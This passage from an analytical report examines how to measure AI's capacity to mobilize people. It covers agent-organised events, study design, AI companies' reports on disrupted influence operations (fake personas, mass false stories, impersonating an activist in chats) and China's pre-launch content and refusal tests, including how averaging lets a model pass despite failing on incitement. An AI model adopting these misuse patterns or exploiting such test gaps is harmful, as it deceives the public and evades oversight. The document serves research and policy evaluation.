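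Newer agents tried to organise park clean-ups in New York and San Francisco. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, an AI-written summary that may contain errors, reports 13 sign-ups but not how many people came. Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for helpers. Much of the recruiting depended on one volunteer who liked the project, promoted it on Tumblr and brought a group of four. The agents also gave out an address three miles from the right park but corrected it before the event.

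Better models do not automatically draw more people. The village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the 2026 agents were much more capable. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, partly because the organisers had closed the agents' chat to visitors and partly because AI fundraisers were no longer a novelty.

Recruiting is easier when people are already in the same place. In June 2026, residents of a month-long "popup village" in California received personal AI agents that could look for useful contacts for them. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports that 239 agents took part. The system found 9,688 possible connections and showed people 572 of them, and both sides started chatting in 147. One resident wanted to take a trip to the coast, and agents passed the idea along until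 another resident set up a group for it.

Some residents also had AI personas divide $10,000 of community money among 35 proposals. The money makes this a real group decision, but those residents did not confirm the final allocation. The organisers hope that future agents will handle conditional commitments, such as hosting a dinner if at least six people would come, which are effectively participation thresholds. The trial cannot show how many trips or friendships the agents added, because the village's sociable residents would have had many without them.

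### What a usable test would record

A test of joint action could use something lawful and harmless, such as a neighbourhood clean-up, and would need to measure more than opinions.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| People recruited | Count who turns up, compared with similar groups without the AI |
| Perceived support | Ask people how many neighbours back the plan and will come, then compare their guesses with the true numbers |
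| Persistence | Count who returns to a later event after the AI has stopped contacting people |
| Human labour saved | Log organisers' hours and divide them by the number who attend |

The table should include labour because an AI could be useful without recruiting more people. If an organiser spends 40 hours to bring 20 people, that is two hours per person. If the same organiser spends 10 hours with an AI to bring 15, that is 40 minutes per person, and the organiser could spend the time saved on further events.

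Researchers would have to assign whole neighbourhoods to the AI or the control condition. If they assigned individuals, people in the control group might come because their neighbours did, and the comparison would miss part of the effect. Assigning groups has a price, because members of a group tend to behave alike and each one adds less information:

**effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

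Here m is the size of each group and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly its members behave. With 20 groups of 50 people and a ρ of 0.05, the 1,000 participants provide about as much statistical information as 290 independent ones. If the members of each group either all act or all don't, ρ is 1 and the participants provide only as much information as 20 independent ones. Tests of collective action therefore need many groups, which helps explain why nobody seems to have run one.

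The control groups should have an ordinary sign-up page that shows how many people have joined. People can see from that count whether others are coming, so if the control groups had no tool, researchers could credit the language model with an effect that a much simpler program would have had.

Testing how people respond to simulated agreement requires more care. Researchers could recruit volunteers to a closed discussion site, tell them in advance that some accounts may be artificial, and randomly vary how many AI accounts back a harmless proposal while keeping the arguments the same. They could then ask the volunteers to estimate what share of the human members support the proposal, and offer them a real chance to take part in it. If perceived support and participation rose with the number of AI accounts while the volunteers' own opinions of the proposal stayed the same, that would be good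 evidence that the apparent majority had increased participation.

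## What reports on disrupted influence operations show

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to real propaganda campaigns, so most evidence about AI in influence operations comes from the companies whose models the operators used. OpenAI and Anthropic ban accounts that they connect to such operations and publish reports on some of them. The reports describe what the operators asked a model to do and how far the results appear to have spread. They have no control groups and do not measure anyone's opinions.

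### From a suspicious account to a published case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations from December 2025 to August 2026. An investigation can start when software flags requests typical of these operations, such as choosing targets or writing campaign material, or when an outsider sends a tip. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary company Wagner pointed Anthropic to a case in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI pointed it to one in Kenya.

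Investigators then try to work out who is behind the accounts. Iranian users had hidden their location but named their institutions and jobs while talking to Claude. About 70 news sites that looked independent shared a hosting set-up, and in September 2025 the network published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. A word-for-word match is even better evidence, as when the X account of the Russian outlet Sputnik Africa posted text exactly as Claude had written it.

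The company bans the accounts, shares identifying details with other firms and sometimes with the authorities, and improves its detection software. It publishes only some of what it finds. Anthropic chose to publish its most notable and novel cases, and warns that they are not typical of misuse.

An AI company can read operators' requests while they are still preparing an influence operation, whereas a social network usually notices the operation after its posts have begun to circulate. But Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot directly observe an operation once it goes live. To estimate how many people saw a post, its investigators have to search public sources and rely on other companies' data.

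A company's investigators also miss work that operators do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT to write instructions for a video generator that OpenAI could not identify. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an operator that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

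### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate an operation's spread on a scale created by Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) argued that investigators cannot practically measure changes in opinion while an operation is running. But they can observe whether its content moves from the community where the operators planted it to new ones. Nimmo calls each such move a breakout.

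| Category | Evidence required | Example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died out within hours |
| Two | Content reaches new communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without reaching new communities | Spamouflage, a pro-China network whose posts on three platforms got reactions only from its own accounts |
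| Three | Content reaches new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before news organisations covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report or reproduce the content | Tweets by fake Russian accounts that the Los Angeles Times included in an article |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent outsider repeats the message | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
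| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the content calls for violence | Russia's 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, so it can rise and later fall. Hostile attention also counts, because an article that attacks a false claim still shows it to new readers. Few operations stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads by itself on several platforms tends to attract journalists, which moves the operation to Category Four.

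The scale helps investigators decide which operation to deal with first, but it is a poor measure of how many people an operation mobilized. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency secretly organized two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people at one of them to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, and about 60 came to oppose them. Nimmo still places the operation in Category Six, the highest on the scale, because it risked violence. An investigator who found it beforehand would have had to act urgently.

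### Operations with few readers

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operations had not significantly increased their audience by using the company's services. According to The Decoder, none of them rose above Category Two. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI let operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

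Three later cases fit that description.

| Operation and date of report | Engagement | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News, October 2025 | 172 followers on the main X account, an average of 105 likes per TikTok video and 5,100 views per YouTube video | Two |
| Chinese-linked posts about American technology policy, June 2026 | Little or none for most posts | One |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Few views for typical posts, but generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Lower end of Three |

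The Stop News case shows that a rating can be wrong. OpenAI first put the operation in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have arranged partnerships with British websites. OpenAI lowered the rating after research by the French agency VIGINUM and others found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge.

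OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns. In one, operators posing as Americans blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. The other criticised American tariffs and technological dominance, and was connected to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The Category One rating fits the second campaign, which OpenAI found on X, better than the first. OpenAI describes the first campaign as posting on several platforms, which would put it in Category Two even without a breakout.

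OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and was a target. That interest is no reason to doubt that the accounts were fake, but it may have influenced which cases the company chose to publish. The published cases do not show that opposition to data centres is largely foreign, and OpenAI describes the operators as exploiting existing public concerns.

The August case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), involved a more elaborate front called the International Burke Institute. It presented itself as an expert community in Israel and published a national sovereignty index that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's site, while the articles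 and country reports came from other sources.

The Telegram figures are the best sign of an audience, but they are hard to interpret. Some followers may be fake, some may follow several of the channels, and others may never read a post. Even 20,000 attentive readers would be a small share of the population of any country the channels targeted.

In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Jessica Brandt agrees that the reach was modest but considers the infrastructure more important. Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fake research papers on real academic sites. A convincing institute could be useful to its operators for years, so the views on its first posts would not measure its full value to them.

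### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines. Both had more success with real news outlets. Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category Five.

Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators also placed invented stories in legitimate news media and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian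 propaganda.

Under Nimmo's criteria, stories in the mainstream media are enough to place an operation in Category Four, while Category Five requires a prominent outsider to repeat its message. An official who publicly denies a claim could meet that requirement, since the criteria don't depend on whether the attention is friendly. Whether it is friendly matters for public opinion, because a minister's denial may introduce a forged document to millions of people and convince most of them that it is false.

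The rating also applies to the whole operation, in which ChatGPT played a limited part. The operators used it mostly for internal reporting, such as accounts of their work for superiors, and also for translation and editing. Local employees of the operation's fake research centre, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, seem to have written much of what the centre published. ChatGPT's clearest contribution to the campaign itself was a set of fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. The operation might have received the same rating without a language model if people had written the forgeries.

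Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT more directly. Its operators invented seven journalists, had the model improve their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched the articles to editors. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

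The articles did better because the outlets already had readers. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure does not measure how many people read any particular article. If one follower in a thousand read an article, it had about 2,000 readers from Facebook.

Whether such articles count as a breakout into mainstream media is also debatable. Nimmo defined traditional media as outlets that do not mainly publish online, such as newspapers and broadcasters. Most of the outlets that accepted the Iranian articles were small and midsize online publications. Applied strictly, his definition would exclude many of them, even though an online magazine can have more readers than a local newspaper.

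OpenAI judged that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Together, the two operations suggest that access to an audience matters more than the amount of text. The same Iranian operators got little response when they mass-produced comments, but much wider distribution when they persuaded a few editors.

### Anthropic's nine cases

The operations in Anthropic's September report range from a single person in Kenya to Iranian state institutions.

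| Operation | What the operators made or managed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run media work in the Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | Four |
| Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, false personas and posts in several languages | Three |
| One operator supporting Bangladesh's Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
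| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two |
| Network aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK | Fake spokespeople and an impersonated activist | Two |
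| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | One |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given |

Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. State media outlets, which already had radio frequencies and television channels, reached the widest real audiences. Even for these outlets, there is little evidence about the reach of particular items. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' total output involved Claude.

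Anthropic seems to apply the scale more loosely than Nimmo did. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the channels that posted them. It gave the Emirati campaign the same rating because the campaign ran on several platforms. Without signs that outsiders had spread the content, both would fit Nimmo's Category Two.

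The Category Four rating has a similar weakness. According to the researchers who tipped off Anthropic, Wagner had created and funded the radio station in the Central African Republic. Broadcasting on a station that the operation's backers already control can reach people, but it is not a breakout. Local news outlets also carried the content, which supports the rating better. These differences make it risky to compare averages between companies or to treat a rise of one category as a fixed increase in influence.

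The Breakout Scale also may not measure what an operation is trying to achieve. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works well for operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. For example, the MEK-aligned network had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. The contacts apparently thought they were talking to someone they knew. A few dozen such conversations would score low on the scale, but each might be more persuasive than a post that thousands of people scroll past. Anthropic has no measurements of what the contacts believed before or after the conversations.

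In the Emirati case, the operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Anthropic writes in its summary of trends that ghost-written testimony was delivered at a live session, but in its account of the case it says it could not confirm that any testimony reached its intended audience. Whether the testimony reached the Council matters more for judging this operation than the number of fake accounts does.

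### Uplift in speed, scale and depth

Anthropic judges uplift in terms of harm, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. It explains this approach in its chapter on hacking, where it reports, for example, that attackers gained full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours. The chapter on influence operations gives no uplift figures, but several of its cases contain relevant evidence.

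The reports give the most evidence about scale. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone, rotating through 29 Claude accounts. A custom program asked for 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, so the 300 known stories correspond to about 100 batches. One person could not have written that many stories as quickly by hand, but Anthropic does not report how much the operator produced before using Claude.

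The Malaysian case is an example of depth, if depth means doing work that would otherwise be beyond an actor's skills or resources. A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build software that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic likewise judges that the Iranian institutions would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office to produce their plans. That estimate is plausible, but the investigators are comparing the operation with a hypothetical office.

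The reports contain almost no evidence on whether AI made the work faster, because they do not include how long the same tasks took without it. In Kenya, the operator had already chosen the messages and often supplied drafts, and Claude mainly produced many versions of them and made them sound natural. The Russian state-media staff already had working newsrooms. In both cases, an investigator who sees only the AI accounts cannot tell how much the operators produced before they used AI.

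Publishing more does not necessarily increase influence. The French agency's network put out an average of about 127 articles per site in roughly 20 languages, but most of them got little visible response.

### Comparing an operation before and after it adopts AI

A better way to estimate uplift is to compare one operation before and after it adopts generative AI. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues did this for a propaganda website with ties to Russia in *Generative propaganda*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. After the site began using generative AI, it published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

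The site therefore seems to have increased its output without making its articles less convincing. This is stronger evidence of uplift than a count of articles from a banned account, because the site's earlier articles provide a baseline. But survey participants were given the articles to read, so the survey cannot show whether the additional articles reached more readers.

The site may also have grown for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a larger budget or an approaching election. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing it with a similar site that did not adopt AI:

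**estimated uplift = change at the site that adopted AI − change at the similar site**

If the first site goes from 10 articles a day to 30, and the second goes from 10 to 15 over the same months, the estimated uplift is 15 articles a day. The other 5 articles in the first site's increase probably reflect something that affected both sites. The method assumes that the two sites would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is hard to check for organisations that hide what they are doing.

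Stop News offers a rougher comparison over time. Between 2024 and 2025, its operators moved towards short videos and combined several AI tools, including one that produced an artificial newsreader. OpenAI still found limited audiences and no sign that other people had shared the videos or that news media had cited them. At least for this operator, more elaborate production had not solved the problem of distribution.

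### Why reach is a poor guide to capability

The reports can include only operations that investigators detect, so these cases may not show that language models are weak tools for moving public opinion. Suppose 100 operations use a company's models, 80 of them careless and 20 careful. If the company catches 60 percent of the careless ones and 10 percent of the careful ones, it finds 48 careless operations and 2 careful ones. Careful operations then make up 4 percent of the known cases but 20 percent of the total.

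It is uncertain whether the known operations are less successful than the undetected ones. Operators careful enough to avoid detection may also be better at finding an audience, but an operation that reaches millions of people gives journalists and platforms more chances to notice it. The companies also prefer to report unusual cases, which skews the published sample in a different way.

Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so their low ratings may also reflect the timing of the ban. A network with ten real readers after two weeks might have had thousands after a year. This explanation is less convincing for the French network, which had already published roughly 9,000 articles.

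Operators' own figures are not reliable evidence of success, because operators have reasons to exaggerate to clients and superiors. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of engagements for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure. The same software let users choose how many artificial views to give an account, and one user requested a million. Internal reports like those in Dark Clark can show what operators intended and whom they answered to, but investigators need outside evidence for any success the operators claim.

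Some operations leave no record with an AI company because operators can run open models on their own computers, where the developer cannot read requests or close accounts. OpenAI's June report repeats a finding from *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models of this kind. The Chinese-linked accounts that OpenAI caught may therefore be a small and unrepresentative part of the activity. A fall in reported cases could mean that operators have given up or that they have switched to models nobody monitors.

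Even perfect data on how far a story spread would not show whether it changed opinions. People may share a false story because they believe it or because they find it ridiculous, and it cannot convert readers who already agreed with it. Nimmo similarly says that breakouts indicate potential impact, which may differ from actual impact. An operation also provides little evidence of a model's persuasiveness if it uses the model for translation, office work and short comments rather than the long conversations tested in experiments.

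High ratings are also poor evidence of model capability. The highest rating OpenAI gave an influence operation rose from Category Two in May 2024 to Category Five in October 2026, while models improved greatly, but this does not show that better models caused wider spread. Dark Clark, the Category Five operation, relied on deceived employees and planted stories, and used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork.

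### What evaluators can learn from the reports

The reports are good evidence of what operators use models for. Most persuasion experiments test whether a model can win an argument, while the operators in these cases often wanted translations, account-management software or reports for their superiors. To estimate how much a model would help operators, evaluators should compare it with ordinary tools on those tasks too.

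A single well-documented case can also prove that something is possible, even if the sample is biased. Bogus Bylines shows that editors at about a dozen outlets accepted AI-edited articles credited to invented journalists. In the Bangladeshi case, one person automated the production of hundreds of false stories. Neither case shows how common such operations are or how many people they convince.

Reports from different companies are more informative when they cover the same operators. OpenAI saw signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, an organisation with roots in Wagner's influence work, and Anthropic linked its case in the Central African Republic to the same organisation. If both attributions are right, Politology used two companies' models on two continents, and neither company could have learned this from its own records alone.

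Brandt argues that AI companies should publish such reports as routinely as social media companies do, partly to give researchers and journalists leads. More frequent reports would help most if they included the data needed to estimate uplift. For each operation, a company could state when the operators began using AI, how much they published per month before and after, how many people worked on the operation, and how many outsiders shared what they published. It could also publish the total number of operations it investigated, including those it chose not to describe, so that readers could tell whether a widely spread story was one case in ten or one in a thousand.

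## China's test for social mobilization capability

AI companies can mostly choose whether to report on influence operations, and they report on them after the event. China requires providers to assess online services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" before launch. The phrase is older than ChatGPT, and regulators first applied it to news and comment sections, though it sounds like a name for a model's ability to change what many people think or get them to act together.

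### From comment sections to chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, used an early version of the phrase in its rules on online comments, *互联网跟帖评论服务管理规定* (2017). From October that year, the rules applied to websites, apps and other platforms that had "news and public opinion attributes and social mobilization functions" and let users post comments or replies.

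Rules for online news followed in December, published in translation by DigiChina as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017). They required news providers to assess any new function with a public opinion nature or mobilization capability, and also any change in technology or number of users that greatly altered those properties. The authorities then carried out their own assessment, normally within 45 working days of receiving the full documents. Its thoroughness depended partly on the function's mobilization capability, but the rules gave no scale for measuring that capability.

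In November 2018, the regulator extended the duty beyond news. Article 2 of the new provisions, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming and similar services, plus any other service that offers a channel for public opinion or can "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, translates the last phrase more mildly as the capacity "to engage social participation in particular activities". The Chinese verb covers mobilization in general, so the definition could include charity drives as well as riots.

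Under Article 3, a provider must carry out an assessment in five situations:

- It launches a service with these properties or adds such a function to an existing one.
- New technology greatly changes the service's public opinion attributes or mobilization capability.
- A marked increase in users has the same effect.
- Unlawful or harmful information has spread, which suggests that existing safeguards are inadequate.
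- The cyberspace authorities or the police ask for an assessment in writing.

The provisions set no threshold for a marked increase in users. Growth from 10,000 users to a million plainly qualifies, but a provider whose service grows by a fifth has to guess whether that counts.

Generative AI came under the same category in 2023. The April draft, available in English from AGORA as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, would have required an assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public. Article 17 of the final measures, in force since August 2023, requires one only for services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability.

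That change may have exempted few chatbots. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, an analysis by a Chinese law firm, reports that in practice the 2018 category covers virtually all products with interactive information functions. A private chatbot differs from the forums and live streams on the list because its users can't see or address one another, but that matters little under such a broad reading. The lawyers were describing their experience with the 2018 assessments and did not count regulators' decisions, so there may be exceptions.

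### Assessment, filing and review

The 2018 assessment mainly examines whether the provider can control what its users do. It covers the provider's security staff, checks on users' real identities, records of their activity, handling of complaints and harmful posts, and arrangements for helping the police and security agencies. It also covers technical measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization".

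A provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. It sends the report to the local cyberspace authority and the police before launching a service or introducing a major new technology, or within 30 working days in the other three situations. Officials review the report in writing, can order a new assessment, and can inspect the company. If a provider refuses to do an assessment, the authorities publish a notice that its service carries security risks.

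The process for generative AI is more demanding. Zhong Lun's lawyers reported that officials usually finished reviewing a 2018-style report within a month, and that reports on AI products normally ran to more than a hundred pages. They also found the legal basis unclear, because Article 17 only requires providers to follow "relevant provisions of the state".

Providers now either file with the national regulator or register with the local cyberspace office. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from 20 November, applications register if they directly use an already filed model, for example through a programming interface. Other generative AI services in the category file.

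| Procedure | New in September and October 2026 | Total by 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing of a service | 133 | 1,245 |
| Registration of an application or function | 224 | 955 |

In those two months, registrations grew by about 31 percent and filings by about 12 percent. Much of the growth therefore comes from products built on models that have already passed. Each product must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. The notice does not include the number of rejected services, so these totals do not show how hard it is to pass.

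Registration makes sense if the regulator is mainly concerned with what the underlying model will write. It would be a weak check on persuasion, because the British experiments showed that the same model can be much more or less persuasive depending on its instructions.

### The 31 risks in the national standard

The detailed tests are in national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). According to its introduction, the standard is mainly for generative AI services in the public opinion or mobilization category, and it supports filing, registration and testing. The letters "GB/T" mark a recommended standard, but a provider that ignored it would probably find filing difficult. CSET considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given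 the competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, spreading harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, gender or occupation | 50 |
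| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

Two of the eight risks in the first group mention incitement. One is inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The other combines inciting separatism with undermining national unity and social stability. The group also includes promoting terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence. The list does not mention strikes, petitions or demonstrations, but a reviewer could decide that a call to strike undermines social stability.

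Evaluators draw questions from three banks, which they should update at least once a month.

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable answers in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

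An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90 percent requirement applies to the model's answers before any filter removes or changes them. A service can therefore perform better than its model, since a filter can block some unacceptable answers before users see them.

The third bank tests whether a model refuses too often, so a model can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. Its questions cover China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Anthropic's election test mixes harmful and legitimate requests for the same reason. In the Chinese test, however, a model that answers a question about the political system can still fail if its answer, for example, harms the national image.

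Because the 90 percent figure is an average over all the risks, a model can do very badly on incitement and still reach it. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions includes only the minimum of 50 on each of the two incitement risks. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 incitement questions. A model that answered all of these unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score about 95 percent.

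The refusal test is more likely to expose this weakness. The refusal bank must have at least 20 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. If a bank of 500 had only the minimum on each of the two incitement risks, a sample of 300 would contain about 24 incitement questions. A model that answered all 24 would fail, because it may answer no more than 15 of the 300. A model that answered every question about separatism but refused everything else would answer only about 12 and would probably pass.

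### Testing content without testing persuasion

The Chinese category depends on what a service lets the public do and, in part, on how many people use it. The standard then tests what the model writes. Neither measures how much the model changes people's opinions or how many people it gets to act.

The standard's scores identify models that write forbidden text, but they don't show which models can mobilize people. A chatbot could score 100 percent on acceptable answers and still get an extra fifth of its users to sign a petition for a children's charity, using only accurate and inoffensive arguments. The petition experiments suggest that an effect of this size is realistic. Another chatbot would fail if 12 percent of its test answers included separatist slogans, even if it convinced nobody.

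Several parts of the Chinese rules come closer to measuring mobilization. Article 2 of the 2018 provisions refers to a service's ability to get the public to do something, which could in principle include a very persuasive chatbot. But the provisions don't specify how much influence a service must have or how to measure it. A regulator can decide that a messaging group has mobilization capability simply because its members could use it to organise.

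The 2018 assessment examines the provider's safeguards against losing control over mobilization. A platform might satisfy it by showing that it can quickly close a large chat group or stop a post from spreading. Such evidence would be relevant to collective action but would not show whether the platform's chatbot could persuade anyone to join.

Ethics rules from 2026 come closest to a capability test. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, says outside experts must review algorithmic models that can guide "social consciousness" and human-machine systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health. CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, says the ethics reviews are meant to prevent threats to human life and to the "Communist Party-led social order".

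Guiding social consciousness sounds much like changing public opinion, but experts could judge a model's ability to do it from the model's purpose and design, without testing it on people. The rules also let a developer skip the expert review if the model has already completed a filing that included an ethics review. For many public chatbots, the content tests may therefore be the only substantial check before launch.

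A government may not need to measure persuasion if it can stop a model from discussing certain causes at all. A chatbot that always refuses to argue for separatism won't persuade its ordinary users to support separatism, however persuasive it is on other subjects. A refusal test is sensible for that narrow purpose, and far cheaper than an experiment with thousands of participants.

The argument is weaker for influence on subjects outside the list of 31 risks. Velez and colleagues built an assistant that covertly argued for or against a basic income, and few of its arguments would have matched any of those risks. Refusals also depend on the model's safeguards, which users of an open model can remove.

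The legal scope leaves another gap. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) explains that the 2023 measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and products that companies use internally. An influence operation that runs an open model on its own computers to write thousands of posts doesn't offer a public AI service, so it would apparently have no duty to file with regulators. The platform that carries the posts has its own duties, but nobody would have assessed how much the model added to the operation.

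### User numbers for human-like services

China has replaced "marked growth" with exact numbers for one type of chatbot. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services, such as virtual partners, that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. They don't cover customer service, work assistants, education or question answering unless these involve that kind of interaction.

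A provider must assess such a service before launch, after new technology causes a major change, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when it might threaten national security or the public interest. The authorities can also require assessments in other situations. The provider sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office, which shares it with other departments, according to a translation of Article 22 by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026). The provincial office reviews these reports every year.

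The monthly threshold is low, at roughly one person in 14,000 in a country of about 1.4 billion. European law also uses user numbers to decide which services have extra duties. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it applies equally to a companion that never mentions politics and one that talks about politics every day.

The assessment must include the number of users, their age distribution and how long they use the service. Those figures would help an evaluator estimate the chatbot's reach, but not how often it discusses a public issue or whether its users change their minds.

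The measures do bar providers from inducing emotional dependence and from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), also mentioned algorithmic manipulation and misleading information, and its ban did not require harm to the user's rights and interests. The final wording better fits a lonely person who spends their savings on a virtual partner than someone who changes their mind about a tax. Another clause addresses public disorder by prohibiting content that incites confrontation between groups, but it too concerns what the chatbot writes.

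App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before they list it. This may be more effective than the fines, which are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), because a company with a million users could easily pay that amount but might not survive losing access to app stores.

### Why mobilization became a security concern

Officially, the 2018 provisions protect national security, social order and the public interest. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites an official who said the 2026 measures aim for the healthy development and well-regulated use of human-like services. The article also lists users' emotional dependence as a growing risk. This concern differs from the 2018 one and helps explain why so much of the newer rules deals with children, elderly people and time limits.

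Critics see the older category mainly as a tool of political control. The China Media Project argued in 2018 that the category was meant to make the internet safer for the government and the Communist Party rather than for users. It traced the rules to a fear that new communication technologies could overwhelm the government's control of public opinion. Rogier Creemers, who translated the provisions for DigiChina, wrote that the government's idea of cybersecurity includes the danger of destabilising public opinion or mobilization.

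The provisions support this criticism. They require providers to check users' identities, keep records of users' activity, and have arrangements for helping security agencies. These measures can help the police investigate fraud, but they also make it easier to find the organiser of a protest. The national standard puts incitement to subvert state power first among its risks.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts provided the best-known evidence that Chinese censors care especially about collective action. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Even posts that harshly criticized the government were no more likely to disappear than others. Censors mainly removed posts about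 events that could bring people together to act, whether the posts supported or opposed the government.

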